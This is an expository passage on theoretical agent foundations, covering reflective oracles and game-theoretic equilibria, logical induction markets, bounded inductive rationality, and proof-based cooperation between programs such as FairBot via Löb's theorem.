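The theorem needs the oracle to be able to randomize when the probabilities are equal. For the machine that contradicts the oracle, a graph of the required answer against the machine's probability of outputting 1 jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2, and the line representing the machine's behaviour passes through the gap. Allowing every value from 0 to 1 at that point fills the gap with a vertical segment, which the line crosses at a height of 1/2.

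### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, can use the oracle to find the better one. Let U(a) be its expected utility from action a, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's program refers to a helper machine that simulates the environment and outputs 1 with probability

[U(1) − U(0) + 1] / 2.

This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2 and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 otherwise. If the actions are tied, the oracle may answer at random, but either action is optimal. The environment can contain other agents of the same kind without causing an infinite regress, because each of them makes a single query and then acts.

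In matching pennies, let m be the probability that the matcher chooses heads and s the probability that the switcher does. If heads is action 1, the matcher's helper machine outputs 1 with probability s, and the switcher's outputs 1 with probability 1 − m. If s were above 1/2, the matcher would always choose heads. The switcher would then always choose tails, making s equal to 0, a contradiction. A similar contradiction follows if s is below 1/2, so s must be 1/2. The same argument gives m = 1/2. The players reach these equilibrium probabilities because the oracle answers their queries at random.

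Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents play a Nash equilibrium in every one-round game of this kind, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes them play it. Conversely, given finitely many queries about machines that query the oracle only about one another, and only a limited number of times, one can construct a game whose equilibria provide consistent answers. For ten queries about machines that consult the oracle at most three times each, the game has 70 players. Finding the answers this way requires finding a Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-complete in general.

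### How computable a reflective oracle can be

The fixed-point theorem shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no method of finding one. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their program lists all queries and works in stages. At stage k, it assigns each of the first k queries a probability of yes that is a multiple of 2^(−k). It then runs the machines for at most k steps and checks that any outputs so far do not contradict these probabilities.

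The next stage adds a query and allows only small adjustments to the earlier probabilities. If no adjustment passes the check, the program goes back and tries other values. Each stage has finitely many options, and since a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of choices never fails. The program therefore revises each stage only finitely many times, which makes the oracle limit-computable.

No program can use this oracle to solve the halting problem. If one could, a second program could use the first to calculate the oracle's answers, because a halting oracle can compute any limit-computable function to any precision. The second program could calculate the oracle's answer about itself, instead of querying it, and do the opposite without randomizing. The oracle would then have to give a definite answer that is wrong.

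Leike and colleagues proved that no single program can decide the halting problem with every reflective oracle, and concluded that reflective oracles are not halting oracles. Some reflective oracles nevertheless contain the answers to the halting problem, because the definition lets an oracle assign any outputs to a machine that never halts. Wyeth and colleagues show that any probability distribution over sequences is therefore computable with some reflective oracle. For example, an oracle could treat a certain endless machine as outputting 1 on input n if the nth program halts, and 0 if it does not. By the argument above, such an oracle is not limit-computable.

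### Learning to predict one another

To solve the grain of truth problem, Leike and colleagues fixed one reflective oracle and considered all environments that machines with this oracle can compute. The class includes every computable environment. They proved that it also includes environments containing Bayesian agents whose priors cover the whole class, so each agent can have the others among its hypotheses.

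The oracle removes both obstacles that make AIXI's exact policy hard to compute. It fills in the missing probabilities of environments that would otherwise end, and its answers break ties between actions.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply because the class lacks purity. One strategy in the class queries the oracle in round t about what the tth machine will do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore takes an action in at least one round that this strategy has zero probability of taking. Foster and Young's result does not apply either, because its payoffs are arbitrary real numbers, which are almost never computable, whereas the new theorems assume a computable game. The oracle's treatment of machines that never halt also affects the agents' expected values, and can make those of heads and tails exactly equal.

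The 2016 paper suggested that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to agents of this kind, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that it neither proved this nor explicitly constructed the necessary class of strategies. They did both. Their proof uses a mixed strategy ζ that belongs to the class and satisfies

ζ(actions) ≥ c · π(actions)

for every strategy π in the class, where the positive constant c depends on π but not on the actions. A player who expects opponents to follow ζ will therefore learn to predict any strategy in the class. If all players in a known repeated game with computable payoffs start with this belief and respond optimally, their play comes close to an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, for every positive epsilon. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time, even though a Bayesian agent always has a deterministic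 best response. Wyeth and colleagues also showed that the players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian, as the earlier paper had claimed.

A grain of truth is not enough for agents to learn to play well if they do not know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which a matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while a switcher always chooses heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds, although either player could win every round by predicting the other. If both have dogmatic priors, which hold that any deviation probably leads to zero reward forever, neither will ever try anything else.

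Agents that use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this. Wyeth and colleagues showed that some limit-computable strategies of this type work in every computable game, with any number of players. For every positive epsilon, the probability that a given agent's strategy is within epsilon of a best response approaches 1. The agents do not need to know the rules, or even that other players exist. However, the proof requires a prior whose weights add up to 1 and that the agents can compute to any precision with the oracle, which rules out the usual universal weights, 2^(−K).

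The resulting equilibrium may still be bad, because exploration can lead agents into traps. Leike and colleagues also note that agents typically do not learn what would happen in situations that never arise, so their strategies there may be far from optimal.

### Agents that predict themselves

The agents discussed so far predict their environment but not their own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the agent and its environment into a single "universe", and gives the agent a prior over programs that generate the whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour. A short program can describe a universe with two copies of an agent, because it needs to specify the agent only once. The prior therefore favours universes whose agents resemble one another, so an agent's own choice can be evidence about what the others will do.

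This changes the agent's behaviour in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar agent. Suppose it expects its opponent to make the same choice as itself with probability r. With the usual payoffs, cooperating is worth 3r on average, and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r). The agent cooperates if r is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. Evidential decision theory recommends this kind of reasoning. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues use causal decision theory instead, which considers only what an action brings about, so they defect whatever r is. (Agents can also cooperate by proving facts about each other's programs, which requires access to the source code.)

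To include itself among its own hypotheses, an agent again needs an oracle. Reflective oracles work, but they divide the probability of computations that never halt arbitrarily among possible outputs, which can affect the agent's predictions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions about one universal mixture of machines that can query the oracle, and computations that never halt add nothing to the mixture's predictions. However, all agents must share the same prior, and they can make only a limited number of queries before each action. This limit prevents them from planning over an infinite future, although they can look further ahead as time passes.

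Agents of both types converge to a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others. This result is weaker than convergence to a Nash equilibrium, because an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may remain wrong.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own later actions instead of planning them. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a class that contains such an agent. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, for some universal machines, dogmatic beliefs can prevent agents with a fixed planning horizon from ever converging to a best response.

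### One oracle for everybody

The theorems about mutual prediction assume that all agents use the same reflective oracle. This assumption provides some of the coordination that a theory of equilibrium is supposed to explain. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each must choose the left or right side of the road. Both choosing the same side is an equilibrium, whichever side it is. One reflective oracle leads both to choose left, and another leads both to choose right. If the drivers consult different oracles, they may crash, even though each is responding optimally to its own oracle's predictions.

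Learning from experience may not solve this problem. A strategy that is computable with one oracle may not be computable with another, so an agent's prior may give no weight to an opponent with a different oracle. Ordinary computable opponents do not cause this problem, because their strategies are computable with any reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues concede that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is also natural for an agent that predicts itself.

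Designers could in principle give all their agents the same program for approximating a limit-computable oracle. The agents would agree in the limit, but before that they might disagree if they had run the program for different lengths of time. Leike and colleagues hope that their result will lead to practical methods, but the search is enormous even at stage 10, when the program has run each machine for at most ten steps and there are about 10³⁰ ways to assign probabilities to ten queries. Also, no program can calculate how long to wait for reliable answers, because no reflective oracle is computable.

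## Assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements

No program can compute a reflective oracle, so an ordinary agent must often guess what another program will do before it can calculate or prove the answer. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that the agent may need degrees of confidence about an unfamiliar program's behaviour in the meantime. This is called logical uncertainty because the answer already follows from facts the agent knows, such as the program's text.

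### Logical omniscience

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes two reasons why someone who knows a computer's program may not know its output. The input may depend on a coin toss the person did not see, or the person may not have worked out what the program does, for example if it calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. The person can learn how the coin landed only by observation, but can settle the question about π by thinking long enough.

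Standard probability theory can represent uncertainty about a coin flip, but not about a digit of π. It requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact is then a theorem, and every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain about the digit. The same applies to every other theorem, however long its proof. This requirement is called logical omniscience, and I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950.

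The usual defence of the rules, called the Dutch book argument, is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But as Ellery Eells pointed out, a bookmaker can arrange such bets just by knowing a logical fact that the other person does not. Someone who thinks each digit equally likely might sell a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated that it is a 7 can buy the ticket and be certain to gain 90 cents, even though the seller's estimate was sensible. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the rule about implications should apply only after the reasoner has proved the implication, which leaves open what the probabilities should be before then.

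More computing time would not remove the problem, because no program can compute coherent probabilities (ones that obey all the rules) for every sentence of arithmetic. Suppose a program could compute them to any precision and gave the axioms probability 1. A second program could then go through the sentences in order and accept each one or its negation, choosing one whose probability is above 1/3 given everything accepted so far. The accepted sentences would form a computable, consistent theory that settles every arithmetical question, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by Barkley Rosser, rules out. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that the difficulty is even greater if every true sentence must have probability 1, whether or not it is provable, because such probabilities lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy.

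A computable reasoner can therefore only approach coherence. It can easily get every theorem right eventually by giving each sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof and 1 afterwards, but assigning reasonable probabilities before then is hard.

### Prices, proofs and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. Their theory, logical induction, has three components:

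- **Deductive process:** a program that releases a growing, finite set of theorems, Dₙ, by each day n. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers.
- **Market:** a program that gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 on day n. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.
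- **Traders:** programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader must work out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, and the amounts it trades must vary continuously with the prices.

Traders may sell shares they do not own. If a share in φ costs 40 cents and a share in ψ costs 30, a trader that buys three shares in φ and sells two in ψ pays a net 60 cents.

To value a trader's holdings, one considers every world that is still possible. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences that agrees with the theorems released so far and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value in world W of all the trader's cash and shares after day n. The trader exploits the market if the set

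{W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W is possible given Dₙ}

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader can gain without limit while risking only a limited sum. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

For example, suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process releases this theorem on day 20, the trader will have risked less than $10 by then and will gain another 50 cents every day afterwards, so the market is not a logical inductor.

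A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is provable. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. Once the process releases "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every possible world.

### A market that ignores a pattern

Suppose a slow program outputs an even number on every input, but no proof covers all inputs at once. Let φₙ be the sentence "the program outputs an even number on input n". The deductive process can prove φₙ only by running the program, which takes until day 2ⁿ. A market that does not use the pattern prices each φₙ at 50 cents until its proof arrives.

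A trader can exploit this market by buying one share, waiting for the proof, and then buying a share in that day's sentence:

| Day of purchase | Sentence | Day of proof | Total profit by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | φ₁ | 2 | $0.50 |
| 2 | φ₂ | 4 | $1.00 |
| 4 | φ₄ | 16 | $1.50 |
| 16 | φ₁₆ | 65,536 | $2.00 |
| 65,536 | φ₆₅₅₃₆ | 2^65,536 | $2.50 |

The trader needs no explanation of why the outputs are even. It never has more than 50 cents at risk, and its profit grows without limit, although extremely slowly. In a logical inductor, the price of φₙ on day n must therefore approach $1 as n grows, even though the proof will not arrive until day 2ⁿ.

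A toy market with two traders illustrates how the price adjusts. At price p, a sceptic sells p − 0.5 shares in the day's sentence, while the trader that bets on the pattern buys w(1 − p) shares, where w increases with its past winnings. Supply equals demand when

p = (0.5 + w) / (1 + w).

When w is 0.1, the price is about 55 cents. It rises to 75 cents when w is 1 and to 95 cents when w is 9. The winnings come from the sceptic, so they stop when the sceptic's budget runs out.

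### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm combines all polynomial-time traders into one and each day finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

The prices depend on the trades, which in turn depend on the prices. This circularity can be resolved using a rule that adjusts any list of prices. The rule calculates how many shares of each sentence the combined trader would buy at those prices, counting sales as negative purchases. It adds that number to the sentence's price, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. Because the trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged.

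At those prices, the trader can buy only shares that cost $1 and sell only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world. For example, if it buys 0.6 − p shares at price p, the fixed point is 60 cents, where it buys nothing. If it buys one share at any price, the fixed point is $1. A trader that buys one share below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or above has no fixed point, which is why the definition requires continuity.

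The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions for one that is close enough. It accepts a list on day n if the combined trader would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. It can check this because only the sentences being traded matter, and k sentences have at most 2ᵏ combinations of truth values. Over all days, the combined trader gains less than $1.

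Before combining the traders, the algorithm has to limit their losses, or one trader's losses could cancel out another's gains. For each trader and each whole number b, it creates a version with a budget of b dollars, which scales down its trades so that its losses can't exceed b dollars in any possible world. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses anyway, so its version with a large enough budget makes the same trades as the original.

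The algorithm lists all the traders by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, stopping each program when its time runs out. The kth trader on the list starts on day k, and its version with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b) in the combined trader. Together, all the versions can lose at most the sum of b · 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2.

If a polynomial-time trader exploited the market, its weighted gains would grow past this $2 without limit, and the combined trader's gains would therefore have no limit either. But the combined trader gains less than $1, so no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

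By the same calculation, the version of trader k with budget b can gain at most 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader with a budget of $5, this limit is $98,304. For the thousandth trader it has more than 300 digits, so market prices could fail to reflect that trader's pattern for an extremely long time without contradicting the proof.

### What the prices learn

The main properties of logical inductors follow from the criterion alone, so they hold for any market that meets it. In the table, a sequence is "easy to write down" if a polynomial-time program can produce its nth sentence, however hard that sentence is to prove. The theorems assume that the axioms are consistent.

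| Property | Result | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of each sentence approaches a fixed value | None |
| Coherence in the limit | The limiting prices obey the laws of probability | The deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict the axioms |
| Timely learning | The price of φₙ on day n approaches 1 | The sequence is easy to write down, and every φₙ is a theorem |
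| Statistical learning | The price of φₙ on day n approaches p | The sequence is easy to write down, and its sentences are provable or refutable and appear random with frequency p |
| Calibration | About 80% of the sentences priced near 80 cents are true | The sequence is easy to write down, its sentences are provable or refutable, and the proportion of true ones settles down |

Each proof describes a trader that would exploit a market without the property. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, for example, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 and sell it at 60. Or suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. If the prices of the three possible outputs on input n added up to only 90 cents on day n, for infinitely many n, a trader could buy all three shares each time and eventually receive $1. The three prices must therefore add up to nearly $1 on day n for large n, even if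 nobody can yet tell which output is correct.

"Appear random" means that no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence in which the frequency of true sentences differs from p. If the digits of π at certain very distant positions meet this condition, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents until there is time to calculate the digit.

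Calibration can fail when many sentences depend on the same unpredictable fact. Garrabrant and colleagues consider sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in each group are all true or all false depending on a single distant digit of π. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence. But most of the sentences priced at 50 cents so far will have been true after a group of a billion true sentences, and false after a larger group of false ones. If a polynomial-time program can work out each answer before the market prices the next sentence, the average error goes to zero.

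The market can also learn much about halting, even though the halting problem is undecidable. If a sequence of programs is easy to write down and all of them halt, the price of "the nth program halts" on day n approaches 1. If all of them provably run forever, it approaches 0. If they run forever but nobody can prove it, that price need not approach 0, but the price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" still approaches 0 for every computable function f.

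For any sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, the limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total but own an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in any world where the sentence is true.

This caution also affects general laws. A logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic learns to assign high probability to the claim that the axioms lead to no contradiction within f(n) symbols, for any computable f. But its limiting probability that they never lead to one stays below 1, because the axioms cannot prove this. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that this weakness is hard to avoid, because no computable method can approach beliefs that are coherent even in a weak sense, avoid extreme probabilities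 for unsettled sentences, and become certain of a general law once they account for all its instances.

Logical inductors can also predict observations if symbols that the axioms do not mention stand for the bits of the data. The limiting probability of any string is then at least a fixed positive constant times its probability under Solomonoff's universal prior. The limiting probabilities are limit-computable but, unlike the universal prior, not lower semicomputable. They also give positive probability to the set of all complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, to which the universal prior gives probability zero.

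### Prices for sentences about prices

Because the market is a program, some sentences refer to its own prices. One example is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". A share of this sentence is worth $1 if its price on day n is below 80 cents, and nothing otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. Traders can't tell whether the price will be above or below 80 cents, because the amounts they trade must vary continuously with the price. A reflective oracle avoids a similar contradiction by answering at random.

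The market's current prices are also consistent with its predictions of its later prices, a property called self-trust. Roughly, the market's conditional probability on day n for φₙ, given that the price of φₙ on some later day f(n) will be above p, is at least p, with an error that goes to zero as n grows. The sequence of sentences φₙ must be easy to write down, and f(n) must be computable in time polynomial in f(n).

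The assumption about the later price must also be slightly blurred, so that it counts as partly true when the price is just above p. To see why, let φₙ be "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". Assuming that the later price will be exactly 50 cents makes φₙ false, so its probability should be close to 0 instead of 50%. A blurred assumption leaves open which side of 50 cents the price will fall on, so the probability of φₙ remains about 50%. Löb's theorem rules out a comparably general form of self-trust for formal proof systems.

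### How long the learning takes

All these guarantees are about the long run. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so a market could price every sentence at zero for its first trillion days and still meet the criterion.

No program can calculate how long to wait for good prices, either. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence and each threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above the threshold if the sentence were a theorem. One could then search for a proof of the sentence while also checking whether its price was below any threshold after the corresponding day. One of the two searches would always succeed, because a sentence that is not a theorem has a limiting price below $1. This would decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do.

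The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because each day it has to search through lists of prices by brute force and check exponentially many combinations of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff induction, which is also a theoretical standard rather than a practical method. They suggest that a version with only simple, fast traders and approximate prices might work in a limited field, but they did not test this. In their shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), they also concede that how the algorithm updates its probabilities is not very transparent.

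According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory also sets no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimates of how much computation particular tasks require. Levine's September 2026 survey still presents the criterion in its original form, with polynomial-time traders and no limit on how long learning may take. Kosoy and Appel's optimal polynomial-time estimators do specify how fast errors must shrink, but only on average over questions from a known distribution.

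### From beliefs to decisions

An agent needs more than good probabilities to decide what to do. If its time is limited, it must also choose which questions to think about, but one cannot direct the computation of Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm toward a particular sentence.

Another problem is that choosing an action requires comparing it with actions the agent will not take. If a deterministic program outputs "left", the statement "this program outputs right" is logically false. Its price goes to zero, and the market is not guaranteed to give sensible probabilities for what would follow if it were true. Mathematicians reason similarly when they discuss what would follow if a known theorem were false, but Garrabrant and colleagues had no satisfactory account of such reasoning.

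Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the second problem by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward. Given a class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time, a boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

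1. **No overestimation:** in the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
2. **Coverage:** if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations in some rounds. The total reward in those tests, minus the total promised, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

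Suppose that in each round an agent chooses between a distant binary digit of π, different each time, and a known amount x, which alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly x. Because this promise is always accurate, the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis and must eventually estimate a reward of at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, testing this hypothesis yields more than 0.49 on average, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too.

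The same is true for promises even closer to 0.5. The agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.5 in the limit when x is 0.3, and at least 0.7 when x is 0.7. To avoid overestimating, it has to earn at least 0.6 on average, so it must almost always choose the digit when x is 0.3 and the known amount when x is 0.7. Oesterheld and colleagues do not require it to choose this way from the start.

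The theory also handles a problem in which an option's value depends on the agent's choice. Option A pays 1/2. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent cannot both know all logical facts and always choose the better option here. If it was going to choose A, it would know that B paid 1 and choose B, and if it was going to choose B, it would know that B paid 0 and choose A.

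A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose A in almost every round. The hypothesis that recommends B with an estimated reward of 1 always looks better, so the agent has to keep testing it. Each test pays 0. If the agent tests it in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes 20 tests in the first million rounds and loses 10 points out of a possible 500,000.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that agents with limited computing power can meet both conditions. If one option always guarantees at least a certain reward, such agents learn to earn at least that much on average. But these agents consider only the reward in the current round, so the theory does not cover plans that give up reward now to earn more later. It also provides no method for making the best use of ten hours of computing on a given problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could do this for every problem.

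When these agents play a game against each other, they can converge to any pattern of play, including a coordinated one, that gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Cooperation is possible because the coverage condition does not specify when an agent must test a hypothesis. If two agents usually cooperate but always test defection in the same rounds, each will find that defecting earns 1 point, compared with 3 for cooperating. If one tested defection while the other cooperated, it would earn 5 points and conclude that defecting is better.

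## Agents that act on proofs of limited length

An agent that uses logical induction or a reflective oracle assigns probabilities to what another program will do. If the agent can read that program's source code, it may be able to prove what the program will do. Such proofs allow two programs to cooperate even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Programs that read each other's code

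Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program, which receives the opponent's source code as input and outputs an action. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that always defect are in program equilibrium. So are two copies of a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), each copy earns 3 points, while a player who submits anything else earns at most 1. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem using programs that recognize their intended partner and punish everybody else.

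In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the copying program CliqueBot and criticize it as brittle, because two CliqueBots defect against each other if their source code differs by even a single space. A designer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

It would be better to respond to what the opponent does than to how its code is written. An agent could simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other never finish, as in matching pennies. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

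### Löb's theorem

When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 settles which one occurs.

Let □φ be the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "φ has a proof in PA". Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. PA can therefore prove □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it proves anyway. This is surprising, because anyone who believes that PA proves only truths would accept □φ → φ for every φ. If φ is "0 = 1", for example, □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, so PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it also proves that 0 = 1.

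The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Gödel's methods provide a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ.
2. If ψ has a proof, then so does □ψ, because PA can verify any particular proof. Combining the two gives a proof of φ. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, PA proves □φ → φ, so it also proves □ψ → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ.
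4. PA can verify that proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ. With step 3, this gives φ.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". From their source code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so PA proves that if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are both true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", so both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft.

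The two outcomes are asymmetrical because a proof triggers cooperation and defection is the default. The same argument shows that two programs that cooperate unless they can prove their opponent defects will defect against each other, although each seems more cooperative than FairBot.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so earns 3 points when it could earn 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which has a second condition for cooperating. It must also prove that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. (Barasz and colleagues argue that exploiting such opponents is often reasonable. They mention a cold virus, which could make its host sicker but does not, and to which nobody owes a favour.)

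PrudentBot needs a stronger system than PA to check the second condition. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, since an inconsistent PA would prove every statement. PrudentBot therefore adds the axiom that PA is consistent.

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X one can write another that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues do not conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice, because their theorems assume that agents exchange source code with perfect reliability and can run extremely long computations.

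### A budget for proofs

FairBot may search forever and so never defect. A version called FairBotₖ always halts because it searches only proofs of at most k symbols. It may seem that two such programs would defect against each other, because a proof that the first cooperates seems to require a proof that the second finds a proof about the first, and so on, which would never fit into k symbols.

Andrew Critch showed that they nevertheless cooperate if k is large enough, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which appeared in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k symbols, and let φ(k) be a statement about k. Suppose that the proof system proves, as a single general theorem, that

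□ₖφ(k) → φ(k) for all k above some number.

Then there is a threshold k̂ such that φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every k > k̂. If φ(k) is "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ", the assumption follows from the program's code, so both copies cooperate whenever k > k̂.

Critch's proof requires a proof system that can express every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, and use abbreviations. Whenever the system has a proof of l symbols, it must also have a proof that the first one exists, and this second proof must be at most a constant factor longer than l.

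The programs can still cooperate when proofs are limited to k symbols, because the proof that they cooperate only works out what would follow if their searches succeeded, without carrying out those searches. Most of this reasoning is the same for every k, and applying it to a particular k adds a number of symbols that depends on the number of digits in k. If, for example, the whole proof takes 10,000 + 10(log₂ k)² symbols, a limit of 11,000 is too small, since the proof needs about 11,800, but a limit of 12,000 or more is enough.

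Critch reports in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that FairBots cooperate even with different budgets if both budgets are above a threshold and each bot adds a small allowance for the length of its opponent's code.

Stevens (2016) objected in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* that the threshold might be a "non-standard" number. The axioms of PA also hold in structures that contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number, and no program can run for that many steps. The objection would matter if the threshold's existence were proved only inside PA, but it does not affect a proof in ordinary mathematics that the threshold is an ordinary whole number.

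*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of this kind for one system, PA extended with names for the two actions. The proof is in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months, and Lean's small trusted core checked every theorem.

About 96,000 of these lines prove a bound on how much work the system needs to verify its own proofs, which Critch had assumed. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound than the one Critch assumed, because it allows the work to grow as the sixteenth power of the proof's length. This is still enough, since the argument applies the bound only to proofs whose length is a power of log k. But it may require enormous budgets. For example, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k reaches about 3 × 10³².

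Duclaux and colleagues proved that a threshold exists but did not calculate it, so the size of k remains an open problem. Levine asks for an explicit threshold for a specific system. He also asks, more generally, how long the shortest proof of φ can be if the shortest proof of □φ → φ has k symbols. He suggests starting with a weak proof system and two simple agents, and recording the smallest budget at which they cooperate.

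A small threshold would not by itself make FairBotₖ practical. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols, too many for the program to try. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their programs do by proving theorems about them rather than running them.

### Swapping cooperation and defection

Duclaux and colleagues call FairBotₖ DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof, within the same length limit, that its opponent defects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) had left open what happens when the two play each other.

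The answer follows from a symmetry in the proof system. Its axioms give the two actions the values 0 and 1, but do not specify which action has which value. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof therefore produces another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, so DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates if and only if CupodBot finds the swapped proof that DupocBot defects.

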